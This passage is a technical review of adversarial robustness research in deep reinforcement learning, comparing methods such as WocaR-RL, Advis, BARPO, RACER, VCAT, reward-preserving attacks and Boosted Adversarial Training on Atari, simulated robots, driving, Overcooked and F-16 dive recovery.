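WocaR-DQN did best in every game but still lost 81% of its RoadRunner score. Testing only with weaker attacks would have missed this. Under one of them, PGD, which improves each false image over ten steps, WocaR-DQN scored 38,720 in RoadRunner and RADIAL-DQN scored 38,576.

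On the simulated robots, Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers for each type of attack based on reinforcement learning and reported the agent's lowest reward. WocaR-PPO's worst result under any attack was 2,390 on Hopper and 2,722 on Walker2d, compared with 1,529 and 2,248 for PA-ATLA-PPO. Its lead was smaller on Ant, at 3,164 to 2,986. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, while the WocaR agent lowered its body. Lowering the body looks like a more general defence.

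WocaR-PPO took 2 million steps and 2.3 hours to train on Hopper, while the two methods that train an attacker took 5 million steps and more than 5 hours. On Ant, it took 7.5 million steps and 8.7 hours, while they took 10 million steps and more than 12 hours. SA-PPO does less work per step than WocaR-PPO but took 3.0 hours for the same number of steps on Hopper, so differences in implementation probably account for some of the time saved.

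### How much the weights contribute

Liang and colleagues tested the weights by removing them from WocaR-PPO and adding them to SA-PPO. Both methods were more robust with the weights on all four robots, but the results appear only in charts, without exact figures. But Liang and colleagues attribute the "decisive contribution" to the worst-attack value, because WocaR-PPO still outperformed the ATLA methods without any smoothness penalty.

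The weights therefore seem to explain a smaller part of the gain on the robots. Their share on Atari is unknown because WocaR-DQN differs from SA-DQN in both the weights and the worst-attack value, and the ablation covers only the PPO weight. That weight barely distinguishes the two Pong states above, so the ablation is weak evidence about whether concentrating on critical states helps.

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the published WocaR-RL code does not implement the state weights. Liang and colleagues may have used a different version for their experiments, but the published code can't reproduce the ablation.

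### Estimating attacks from recorded episodes

Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, removes the need for a worst-attack critic. It takes episodes recorded without an attack and estimates how they would have turned out under one. For each recorded action, it uses bounds on the network's output to find the least favourable probability an attack could give it, which is the lowest for a good action and the highest for a bad one. It then reweights each episode's return *R*(τ):

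$$\hat J(\pi^{\text{wc}})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)R(\tau_i)$$

The recorded episodes come from the policy π<sub>old</sub>, and π<sup>wc</sup> uses the least favourable action probabilities. Suppose an episode has one choice, and the agent picks a good action worth 10 points with probability 0.8 and a bad one worth 0 with probability 0.2. If an attack can change these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the good episodes count half as much and the bad ones three times as much, so the estimated return falls from 8 to 4.

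The ratios multiply over the steps of a long episode, so a ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 0.00003. A few unusual episodes can therefore dominate the average. Andam and colleagues reduce this problem by using short stretches of each episode, normalising the weights and increasing the attack budget slowly. The estimate is still approximate because the method chooses the least favourable probability separately for each action. These probabilities may not add up to 1, and there may be no single attack that could produce them all.

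### Thousands of attackers

A learned attacker's strength depends heavily on training settings such as the learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against six defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5% of combinations for each defence. An attacker tuned against one agent may therefore be weak against another, making the second agent look safer than it is. Averages can also mislead. In one comparison of five agents, the agent ranked first by both mean and median failed catastrophically against some attackers.

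They therefore tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200. WocaR-RL had the lowest worst-case return of all six methods on all three robots, despite having the highest clean return on two of them. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, had already retrained WocaR-PPO from its official code and reported the median of 17 runs. These are its worst-case returns in the three studies:

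| Robot | Liang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 2,270 | −89 |
| Hopper | 2,390 | 1,171 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 1,064 | 185 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 1,830 | not reported |

Stronger attackers are one possible reason for the decline, but Andam and colleagues also wrote their own implementation and used a newer version of the simulator. They may also have tested WocaR-RL without its smoothness penalty. They write that they didn't add SA-PPO's penalty to other methods, and they list only one robustness coefficient for WocaR-RL, although the full method needs two.

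If they left the penalty out, the experiment doesn't test the state weights. It would instead suggest that the worst-attack value offers little protection by itself, contrary to what Liang and colleagues concluded from their ablation. That would fit a theoretical result in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which bounds the return lost to an attack by a sum of two terms. One term grows with the difference between the normal and attacked action probabilities, and the smoothness penalty is needed to keep it small.

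Li and colleagues' figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason: the official code apparently lacks the weights. In their tests, WocaR-PPO's worst-case results were better than SA-PPO's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but poorer on Hopper and Ant. Neither study repeated the Atari experiments, where WocaR-RL uses the Q-gap. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) calls the method effective with DQN in such tasks, but a test with thousands of attackers could change that assessment too.

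Advis had the best worst-case return on all three robots, at 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. But on Walker2d, SA-PPO's penalty did better when Andam and colleagues averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers. Training without an attacker also saved less time here. For the same number of training steps, WocaR-RL took 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO, the same as ATLA, while PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long. Advis took 1.4 times as long with a similar batch size.

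### The price in clean performance

In WocaR-RL, the constant κ controls how much clean performance the agent gives up for robustness. When Liang and colleagues trained agents with different values of κ, higher values increased the reward under attack but reduced the reward without an attack. Advis also loses some clean performance. Its clean return on Hopper was 2,600, compared with 3,317 for WocaR-RL.

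Li and colleagues argue that the two goals needn't conflict in principle. Their theory covers tasks in which a false observation never looks like a state that calls for a different action. In these tasks, the policy that is best without an attack still chooses the right action under attack, so it is also the best against the attacker. The hidden 3:2 link in CyberStrike violates this condition, because the false observation shows a position that can occur in the game and calls for a different move.

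Even when the condition holds, training may not find that policy. Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with training against the strongest attacker they could compute:

| Robot | Clean return, ordinary | Clean return, robust | Worst case, ordinary | Worst case, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
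| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

They attribute the loss to how training searches for a policy: it makes small changes that improve the expected return and stops when no small change helps. A strong attacker sharply lowers the return of every vulnerable policy, so training gets stuck at a cautious, low-scoring policy if the path to a better one leads through vulnerable policies. In a problem with only two states, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

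The remedy, BARPO, combines ordinary training with training against an attacker that changes the action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimising the return. On HalfCheetah, its clean return was 4,837 and its worst-case return was 3,181. On Ant, they were 5,024 and 2,825. Combining ordinary training with the strongest attacker also restored the clean return on HalfCheetah, but the worst-case return was only about a third of BARPO's.

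### Robust to noise, fragile to brightness

All these experiments define robustness by a limit on how much each number in the observation can change. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents under changes that a camera might cause, such as different brightness, blur, a slight rotation or compression errors. One agent had SA-DDQN training, another had RADIAL training, and a third had ordinary training. Korkmaz did not test WocaR-RL.

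The ordinary agent was more robust to several of these changes across a wide range of strengths. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 made an adversarially trained agent fail almost completely but barely affected the ordinary one. Korkmaz suggests that the difference comes from spatial frequency. Adversarial noise mainly adds fine detail to an image, while a brightness change affects large areas evenly, so training against noise may leave an agent vulnerable to brightness changes.

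The results at fixed settings are more mixed. In BankHeist, the SA-DDQN agent lost 0.3% of its score above the game's minimum when the image was blurred, while the ordinary agent lost 98.3%. Under most of the other changes, all three agents lost more than 95%, so those changes were too strong to show which agent was more robust. The evidence supports the claim that training against small pixel changes can make an agent handle some other changes worse and others better, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

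If Korkmaz measured brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255, even a change of 3.1 is just outside the limit of 3 levels in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Guarantees within that limit would still hold, but they wouldn't cover this slight increase in brightness. Korkmaz's later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), restates the finding as evidence that adversarial training limits generalisation. Li and colleagues suggest instead that enough robustness may improve generalisation, but their experiments use simulated robots and don't test changes to images.

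## VCAT, RACER and reward-preserving attacks: how hard to attack weak states in training

WocaR-RL gives important states more weight in training, but its attack budget is the same in every state. A developer who runs simulated attacks can also vary their strength by state, and it isn't obvious whether weak states should get stronger or weaker attacks. Strong attacks train the policy where it is most vulnerable, but a policy learns nothing from an attack that makes it fail whatever it does.

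### Attacks that are too strong

Much of this research builds on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which alternates between training a policy and training an attacker. The attacker applies disturbing forces, for example to a robot's feet, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) notes that RARL can be unstable even in basic control problems.

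Training can collapse when all actions have the same value. Training makes actions with positive advantages more likely. If the attacker can push the robot into the stairwell whichever way it steps, every action has a Q-value of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the update favours none of them.

A strong attacker can also make a policy too cautious. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which. One cabinet is locked, and the robot loses reward for a failed attempt. An attacker that chooses where the bowl goes will often put it in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns not to try, which is a mistake if the bowl is never in that cabinet in practice. Lanier and colleagues call an attack feasible if some policy could still earn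 a set minimum return under it, and they penalise the attacker heavily for infeasible attacks.

A simpler remedy is to adjust the attacker's overall strength during training. QARL, by Reddi and colleagues, starts with an attacker that acts at random and gradually makes it more rational. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) describes a drone that learns to land at sea. The training program raises the turbulence by 5% when the attacker's win rate is below 20% and lowers it by 5% when the rate is above 40%. Andam and colleagues found they had to raise the attack budget gradually for their agents to converge.

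*Taming the Adversary* (2026) instead has the attacker maximise the ratio of the damage to the squared size of its disturbances. Doubling every disturbance therefore raises this ratio only if it more than quadruples the damage.

### VCAT: seeking out the victim's weaknesses

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *VCAT*, train one car to cause crashes with another. The name stands for vulnerability-aware and curiosity-driven adversarial training. They freeze a driving policy that can already handle ordinary traffic, and train the attacker with PPO to maximise

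$$V^{\text{attacker}}(s)-V^{\text{victim}}(s)$$

where each *V* is the value of state *s* to that car. The attacker can't see inside the victim, so a separate network estimates the victim's value. It uses an assumed reward, which is positive for reaching the destination and negative for acceleration and collisions.

The attacker also earns a curiosity bonus, which works like RICE's exploration bonus. The bonus is computed from the last hidden layer of the victim's value network, so it favours situations that are new in ways relevant to the victim's expected return. Once the attacker has converged, Cai and colleagues freeze it and train the victim against it.

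They tested VCAT at three simulated junctions with two cars each. These are the crash rates of the original driving policy under different attackers:

| Junction | Random starting position | PPO | PPO with victim's value | Full VCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing without signals | 1.2% | 21.6% | 22.2% | 83.4% |
| Right turn with signals | 1.0% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| Left turn with signals | 1.9% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 46.0% |

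The estimate of the victim's value, which was meant to locate the weaknesses, raised the crash rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came with the curiosity bonus. Cai and colleagues attribute the estimate's small effect to errors in the assumed reward. The estimate may also be largely redundant, since the attacker's own reward already encourages collisions that lower the victim's value. They didn't test curiosity without the value network, so the network may still have helped by supplying the input for the bonus.

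To test the hardened policies, Cai and colleagues paired different training attackers with different test attackers. DDPG and TD3 are reinforcement learning algorithms that they used to train rival attackers. Converted from the published non-crash rates, these are the crash rates:

| Junction | Trained on random, tested on VCAT | Trained on DDPG, tested on VCAT | Trained on VCAT, tested on random | Trained on VCAT, tested on TD3 |
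|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 83.6% | 91.8% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Right turn | 23.2% | 18.0% | 0.9% | 10.8% |
| Left turn | 42.9% | 28.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% |

Random starting positions caused crashes only 1% to 2% of the time before any adversarial training, so the low crash rates in the column for random tests are not evidence of hardening. At two junctions, the rate was slightly higher after VCAT training. Training on random positions was ineffective against VCAT, which still caused almost as many crashes as before.

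The TD3 results are more informative because they suggest that the repair also helps against an attacker it wasn't built for. At the right turn, TD3 had caused slightly more crashes than VCAT against the original policy, so its crash rate was probably above 24%. Against the policy trained on VCAT, its crash rate was 10.8%. But Cai and colleagues didn't train a new VCAT attacker against the hardened policy, and they leave adaptive attackers to future research.

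*Keep on Going* (2025) applies a similar idea to humanoid robots. A trained attacker finds vulnerable states in the robot's motion and disturbs the robot there.

### RACER: easing off when the robot is about to fall

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, a different group from the one that sorted attacks by point of entry, take the opposite approach. When they trained a simulated walking robot with RARL, it spent much of its time low to the ground, tilted over and barely moving. Their method, RACER, measures how close the robot is to failure:

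$$R(s)=\sum_i \beta_i R_i(s_i)$$

Each *R<sub>i</sub>* is the amount by which one physical quantity is beyond a threshold set by hand, and is 0 on the safe side. For the walker, the quantities are a torso height below 1.2, an uprightness below 1 and a speed above 2. The weights β are learned during training. The attacker's reward is

$$r_a=-(r_p+R(s))$$

where *r<sub>p</sub>* is the robot's reward. In ordinary RARL, the attacker does best by knocking the robot over as soon as possible and keeping it down. The added term makes this expensive, because the attacker loses reward at every step that the robot spends in a risky state. Here are three invented states with all weights set to 1 and speeds below the threshold:

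| State | Height | Uprightness | Robot's reward | *R* | Attacker's reward in RARL | Attacker's reward in RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Stumbling | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Fallen | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | −1.9 |

Both attackers can apply the same maximum force, but the RARL attacker earns the most reward when the robot has fallen, while the RACER attacker earns the most when the robot stumbles but stays on its feet. The RACER attacker could even increase its reward by pushing a fallen robot upright.

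The deterrent depends on the choice of thresholds, and the walker's speed threshold seems to have the opposite effect. The task rewards running, so the attacker already gains by slowing the robot down, and counting high speed as a risk gives it a second incentive to do so.

Wu and colleagues compared three attackers on this task, Walker-Run, with five random seeds each. Weakening the attack in high-risk states gave substantially higher returns and less variation than ignoring risk. Strengthening it there destabilised training and lowered the final return. The paper reports these results only as curves, and only for this task.

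The main comparison covers four tasks. After training, Wu and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new attacker against it, so this is an adaptive test. These are the mean returns and standard deviations over five seeds. SAC is an ordinary training algorithm, and its policy faced no attacker:

| Task | SAC, no attack | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 260.9 ± 55.8 | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 299.9 ± 46.7 |
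| Hopper-Stand | 119.1 ± 159.8 | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | 190.1 ± 190.7 |
| Cheetah-Run | 275.0 ± 62.0 | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean in every row, but with five seeds and deviations this large, only the Walker-Run result looks like more than noise, and even that isn't certain. RACER also did best when Wu and colleagues changed physical properties such as mass and friction instead of using an attacker.

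Some of this improvement comes from a second change. RACER builds on QARL and also changes how the program estimates Q-values. SAC trains two networks, called critics, to estimate each Q-value and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Under attack, the two estimates differ more. If they are 10 and 4, training uses 4, although the average is 7, so large differences make the Q-values used in training too low. RACER adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two estimates, with a coefficient λ.

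The curves for versions with only one of the changes suggest that both help. Wu and colleagues attribute faster early learning to the risk term, and smoother, less variable training to the critic penalty. They give numbers only for the penalty, from a separate test that starts with plain QARL. At the chosen λ of 0.0001, the penalty alone raised the Walker-Run score from 213.6 to 263.5, a gain of about 50 points. RACER's lead over QARL in the adaptive test was 46 points. These gains come from different tests, so they can't be subtracted, but the critic penalty may account for most of RACER's advantage on Walker-Run, the task Wu and colleagues used to justify the risk term.

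The penalty's effect is uncertain too. The Walker-Run score was 205.2 with λ at 0.001, below plain QARL, and 238.5 with λ at 0.00001. The gain at the chosen λ may therefore be overstated, because selecting the best of several noisy scores favors those that were high by chance.

### Reward-preserving attacks

RACER needs someone to decide which physical quantities indicate danger. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define the limit in terms of return instead. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving at a state-action pair if

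$$Q^{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^{\text{normal}}(s,a)-Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

*Q*<sup>normal</sup> is the best return a policy could achieve without an attack, and *Q*<sup>worst</sup> is the best it could achieve under the strongest attack in the budget. *Q*<sup>ξ</sup> is the best it could achieve under a given attack ξ if it had adapted to that attack. When α is 1, an attack is allowed only if it doesn't reduce the achievable return, and when α is 0, any attack within the budget is allowed.

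Suppose a robot has to cross a narrow bridge to earn a return of 1, and earns 0 if it falls. The strongest attack makes a fall certain, so with α = 0.6, an attack must leave an achievable return of at least 0.6. On the last square of the bridge, a push of strength η knocks the robot off with probability η, so the achievable return is 1 − η and the strength may not exceed 0.4. On the open ground before the bridge, a push only moves the robot aside, and the robot can walk back at no cost. The achievable return there is 0.6 however hard the attacker pushes, so the attacker may use full strength.

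If the bridge has two such squares in a row, the limit on the second square is still 0.4. The achievable return on the first square is therefore already down to 0.6, and any push there would take it below the threshold. As a result, the robot gets no practice under attack on the first square, although a real attacker could strike there.

For small problems with known transition probabilities, Schott and colleagues first compute *Q*<sup>normal</sup> and *Q*<sup>worst</sup>, which give a fixed threshold for every state-action pair. They start with the attack at full strength everywhere. They then alternate between updating the Q-values under the worst attack of the current strength and slowly adjusting the strengths, lowering them wherever the Q-value is below its threshold. This method finds a stable solution, though not necessarily the best one.

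The experiment used a grid with a goal in one corner and penalty squares along the way. Planning against the strongest attack produced a policy that avoided the route to the goal altogether. With α at 0.3, the policy still took the risk into account but reached the goal.

α also determines when a policy should choose a safer route. Apart from a small correction, it switches when the safe route's advantage under the worst attack is more than α/(1 − α) times what it costs in normal conditions. If the safe route normally earns 2 points less, it has to be 3 points better in the worst case at α = 0.6, but only 0.86 points better at α = 0.3. If the budget is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, no route has an advantage, and the policy never switches.

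In larger problems nobody knows the best policy under each attack, so Schott and colleagues substitute a slightly older copy of the policy they are training. A network estimates the return for each attack strength, and the program finds the largest strength whose estimated return meets the threshold. It then draws the attack strength at random, exceeding that limit only about 1% of the time.

The experiments used false observations on HalfCheetah, with three seeds. Training ran for 20 million steps without attacks, then 30 million with them. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at a constant attack strength were robust only near that strength. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader protection. The agent trained with α at 0.6 earned higher returns than the one trained at random strengths, both without an attack and at every attack strength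 tested. With other types of attack, agents trained at a constant strength slightly outperformed the α = 0.6 agent at some strengths.

This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to the state. The random draw in the reward-preserving method averages only about 22% of the limit, while a uniform draw averages half of its maximum. Frequent weak attacks with an occasional strong one may be a better mixture regardless of which states receive them. A fairer control would use the same strengths in randomly chosen states. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) describes a similar control for timing, comparing two schedules with the same average exposure to attacks. The schedule that adapted to the agent's performance preserved performance without attacks better than the one that rose steadily.

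The tests also used simple attacks, based on random directions or a single gradient. Andam and colleagues' experiments with thousands of learned attackers suggest that these results may overstate the agent's robustness.

### Close to failure, but recoverable

The methods partly conflict because each defines "weak" differently. VCAT searches for states that an attacker can exploit. RACER's risk function measures how close a state is to failure, whether or not an attacker can exploit that state. Schott and colleagues want to keep the policy out of states from which it cannot recover.

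A car approaching a junction may misjudge a vehicle that cuts in, even while it still has room to avoid a collision. VCAT searches for this situation, and RACER and the reward-preserving method do little to discourage an attack there. Once no manoeuvre can avoid a collision, RACER and the reward-preserving method both discourage further attack. VCAT has no such limit, because any crash counts as a success for its attacker.

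The methods conflict over the moments in between, when the car is close to a collision but could still avoid it by braking hard. VCAT attacks in these moments, and the reward-preserving method allows such attacks as long as enough return remains achievable. RACER discourages them because *R* depends on the distance to failure, not on whether the car can still avoid it.

Evidence from driving supports training on such moments. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that simulation data with a better mix of near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested recoverable attacks directly in *From Attacks to Curricula*. They counted a traffic scenario as solvable if a rule-based driver that knows where the other cars will go could get through it, and trained the program that generates attacks to favour solvable scenarios. The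 number of unsolvable scenarios in their test fell from 606 to 20, while the average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the attacks were still dangerous but nearly all of them were solvable.

| Training scenarios | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Steps to a crash rate below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.65% | 40.31% | not reached |
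| Unconstrained attacks | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by weakness | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

The gain from solvability alone is small, about the size of the variation between runs. That isn't surprising, since only 4% of the original attacks were unsolvable. The larger gain in normal traffic came from the last row, where a network predicts the policy's probability of success in each scenario and training uses low-probability scenarios more often.

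This targeting probably depends on removing unsolvable scenarios first. An unsolvable scenario always has a predicted success rate near zero, so the program would keep choosing it even after the policy had mastered everything else. Mei and colleagues didn't test the targeting with unconstrained attacks, which would have shown how much removing these scenarios matters.

The Walker-Run result may still be right for its own setting. RACER's robot learned to walk under attack, whereas the driving policy in VCAT and the HalfCheetah agent could already do their tasks when the attacks began. A robot that is still learning to walk already falls often, and extra pushes leave it with even fewer examples of successful walking. Supervised preparation before retraining might reduce the same problem. Repeating Wu and colleagues' three-way comparison on a robot that can already walk would show whether strong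 attacks near failure are harmful in general or only early in training.

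## Overcooked and F-16 control: starting states from which a policy fails

The attackers in VCAT and RACER interfere throughout an episode, but an attacker can also act just once, on the starting state. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) searched for starting states that defeat a game-playing agent, then retrained the agent on them. Five years earlier, in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues had searched for similar states in robot and aircraft simulations. They left the policy unchanged and added a backup controller that takes over when a state looks dangerous.

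### Three changes to a kitchen

Wang and Liu used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two characters put onions into a pot, dish out the soup and carry it to a serving counter. A single agent controls both characters.

The game normally starts with all the counters empty. Before it starts, the attacker may make up to three changes, each of which puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter or puts onions in an empty pot. All of these arrangements could arise in ordinary play, and the agent sees the altered kitchen correctly.

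Playing out every arrangement would take too long, so Wang and Liu record games from the normal start and estimate how much each change would disturb them:

$$J(\hat s_0)=\sum_t \frac{\partial \pi(a_t^*\mid s_t)}{\partial s_t^e}\,(s_0^e-\hat s_0^e)$$

Here *a*\* is the action the policy prefers at step *t*, *s<sup>e</sup>* is the part of the state that describes the kitchen, and *ŝ* is the altered version. The derivative measures how strongly the probability of the preferred action responds to a small change in the input. *J* therefore estimates how much probability the agent's preferred actions would lose over the whole game, assuming the added objects stay where they are. Wang and Liu discard changes that often occurred in the recorded games, since the agent is used to them, and then combine the highest-scoring changes into ten starting states.

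These ten states are the worst only by this estimate. The score doesn't include the reward lost when an action changes, and the straight-line approximation can be badly wrong when an action's probability is close to 100%. Suppose an action's probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and an onion lowers the curve's input from 6 to −4. The probability falls from 99.8% to 1.8%, but the curve is so flat at the starting point that the approximation gives a fall of only 2.5 percentage points. If another onion lowers the input from 0 to −1, the probability falls from 50% to 27%, and the approximation gives a fall of 25 points. The second onion therefore scores ten times as high as the first, even though it lowers the probability by less than a quarter as much.

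### Almost any change is enough

Wang and Liu attacked two types of agent. Self-play (SP) agents had trained only with themselves. Fictitious co-play (FCP) agents had trained with a pool of four partners, each saved at three levels of skill. These are the average scores after some extra self-play training, which Wang and Liu added to make the comparison with their retrained agents fair:

| Layout | SP, normal | SP, random changes | SP, attack | FCP, normal | FCP, random changes | FCP, attack |
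|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 | 88 | 37 | 366 | 235 | 121 |
| Cross | 400 | 36 | 5 | 399 | 76 | 19 |
| Double Rings | 325 | 54 | 39 | 328 | 45 | 38 |
| Double Counters | 305 | 30 | 9 | 324 | 38 | 7 |
| Matrix | 321 | 47 | 11 | 308 | 17 | 1 |
| Clear Div. | 550 | 24 | 5 | 631 | 46 | 5 |

The attack reduced the SP agents' scores by 88% to 99% and the FCP agents' scores by 67% to more than 99%. But random changes alone reduced the SP agents' scores by 74% to 96%. The search lowers scores further, but it is hardly necessary, because these agents fail in most kitchens that differ from the one they trained in.

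Before the extra training, the FCP agents resisted the attack much better than the SP agents. Wang and Liu attribute this to the wider range of situations that varied partners create. Afterwards, the FCP agents had a large advantage only in Coordination Ring. Further practice in a narrow range of situations may have undone some of the FCP agents' robustness.

Starting states found by attacking one agent also harmed the others. Wang and Liu tested each agent on the 40 states they had found by attacking the other four. These did less damage than the states found by attacking the agent itself, but consistently more than random changes.

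### Boosted Adversarial Training

Further training from the starting states that defeat an agent can fail to repair it if the agent earns almost nothing from them, just as training against overly strong attacks can fail. In Clear Div., the attacked agents earned less than 1% of their normal score, so they would rarely receive a reward to learn from.

Boosted Adversarial Training, or BAT, therefore begins with supervised learning, which needs no reward. Wang and Liu record 20 games of 800 steps from the normal start, and create an altered copy *ŝ* of each recorded state *s* by adding the attacker's objects. They then train a new policy to imitate the old one in both versions, using two losses:

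$$\mathcal L_o=\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\big|V(s)-V_{\text{new}}(s)\big|\Big]$$

$$\mathcal L_p=\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{T}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)+\max\big(|V(s)-V_{\text{new}}(\hat s)|-\alpha|V(s)|,\,0\big)\Big]$$

KL measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and *V* is the estimated value of a state. The first loss preserves the agent's behaviour in the normal kitchen, and the second trains it to behave in roughly the same way in the altered one.

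Exact imitation there would teach the agent to ignore the changes, which is a mistake if, say, the pot already contains onions. Wang and Liu therefore loosen the second loss in two ways. A temperature *T* of 1.5 makes the old policy's action probabilities more even, so 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11. The value estimate may also differ from the old one by up to 5% (α = 0.05) without penalty.

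The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning for 8 million steps, compared with 10 million in the original training. Games start from the normal kitchen, the five highest-scoring attacked kitchens or five random ones, similar to how RICE mixes normal and critical starts.

### What the retraining achieved

Wang and Liu compared BAT with RADIAL, and with agents that trained on the same mixture of starting states but without the supervised stage. These are the scores under attack:

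| Layout | SP, extra training | RADIAL | Mixed starts only | BAT, SP agent | BAT, FCP agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 37 | 103 | 221 | 197 | 309 |
| Cross | 5 | 51 | 91 | 196 | 206 |
| Double Rings | 39 | 15 | 154 | 138 | 179 |
| Double Counters | 9 | 53 | 88 | 99 | 121 |
| Matrix | 11 | 15 | 106 | 108 | 58 |
| Clear Div. | 5 | 25 | 114 | 248 | 289 |

RADIAL protects against tiny changes to every input, so it unsurprisingly helps little against a few large ones. It also lowered clean performance by 20% to 45%. BAT raised clean performance in every layout, by 5% to 16% for SP agents and 5% to 25% for FCP agents, compared with the same agents after extra training. Robustness and clean performance conflict less here than in the tests with false observations, because the agent can see which kitchen it is in and so can learn to play well in both.

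Mixed starts alone did better than BAT on the SP agents in two layouts and about as well in Matrix. The supervised stage seems to have made a large difference only in Cross and Clear Div. Wang and Liu don't report what happens when a finished agent goes straight to the second stage, so their reason for adding the first stage is untested. The mixture includes normal kitchens, where the agent does earn rewards, and those rewards may be enough to keep training going.

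The protection extends to arrangements that weren't in the training mixture. Wang and Liu tested the agents on 40 random kitchens after training on only five. After BAT, SP agents kept 51% to 72% of their clean score, and FCP agents kept 50% to 85%. All of these kitchens contained the same kinds of objects and at most three changes, so a blocked passage or a fourth object could still make the agents fail.

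Wang and Liu don't state whether they searched for new attacks against the retrained agents. They seem to have done so, because the agents scored lower in attacked kitchens than in random ones. If they had reused the original ten attacks, five of which were in the training mixture, the agents would more likely have scored higher in the attacked kitchens.

### A search for failures near safe states

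Xiong and colleagues assume that the developer can't inspect or change the policy. They take a state from a safe simulated episode, slightly change some of its numbers, such as a joint angle or the robot's speed, and restart the simulator from the new state. The change is no larger than a set limit and affects the robot's actual state, as if it had stepped on a bump.

They score each restart by its smallest safety margin over the rest of the episode. For a robot that must keep its height *z* above a minimum, this is

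$$L(\tau)=\min_{t}\,(z_t-z_{\text{safe}})$$

A negative score means that the robot fell. If several conditions apply, the score uses whichever is closest to failing.

Bayesian optimisation then searches for restarts with negative scores. It tries ten random changes, fits a statistical model that predicts the margin from the starting state, and uses the model to choose 30 more trials. At 40 trials per step, an episode of 1,000 steps takes 40,000 simulated runs.

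The F-16 task simulates recovery from a dive. The aircraft starts about 3,300 to 3,600 feet up with its nose 65 to 73 degrees below the horizon. At constant speed and direction, it would hit the ground in six to eight seconds. The policy has to level the aircraft while keeping airspeed and other quantities within limits.

The search matters far more in F-16 control than in Overcooked. Only 0.01% of random starting states made the policy fail, compared with 2.60% of the states the search tried.

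### A detector and a backup controller

A detector trained on the search results classifies each state as safe or unsafe. Xiong and colleagues label every state in a safe run as safe, and every state after the change in a failed run as unsafe. Other researchers similarly train crash predictors on data from fuzzing, which tests a program on many altered inputs.

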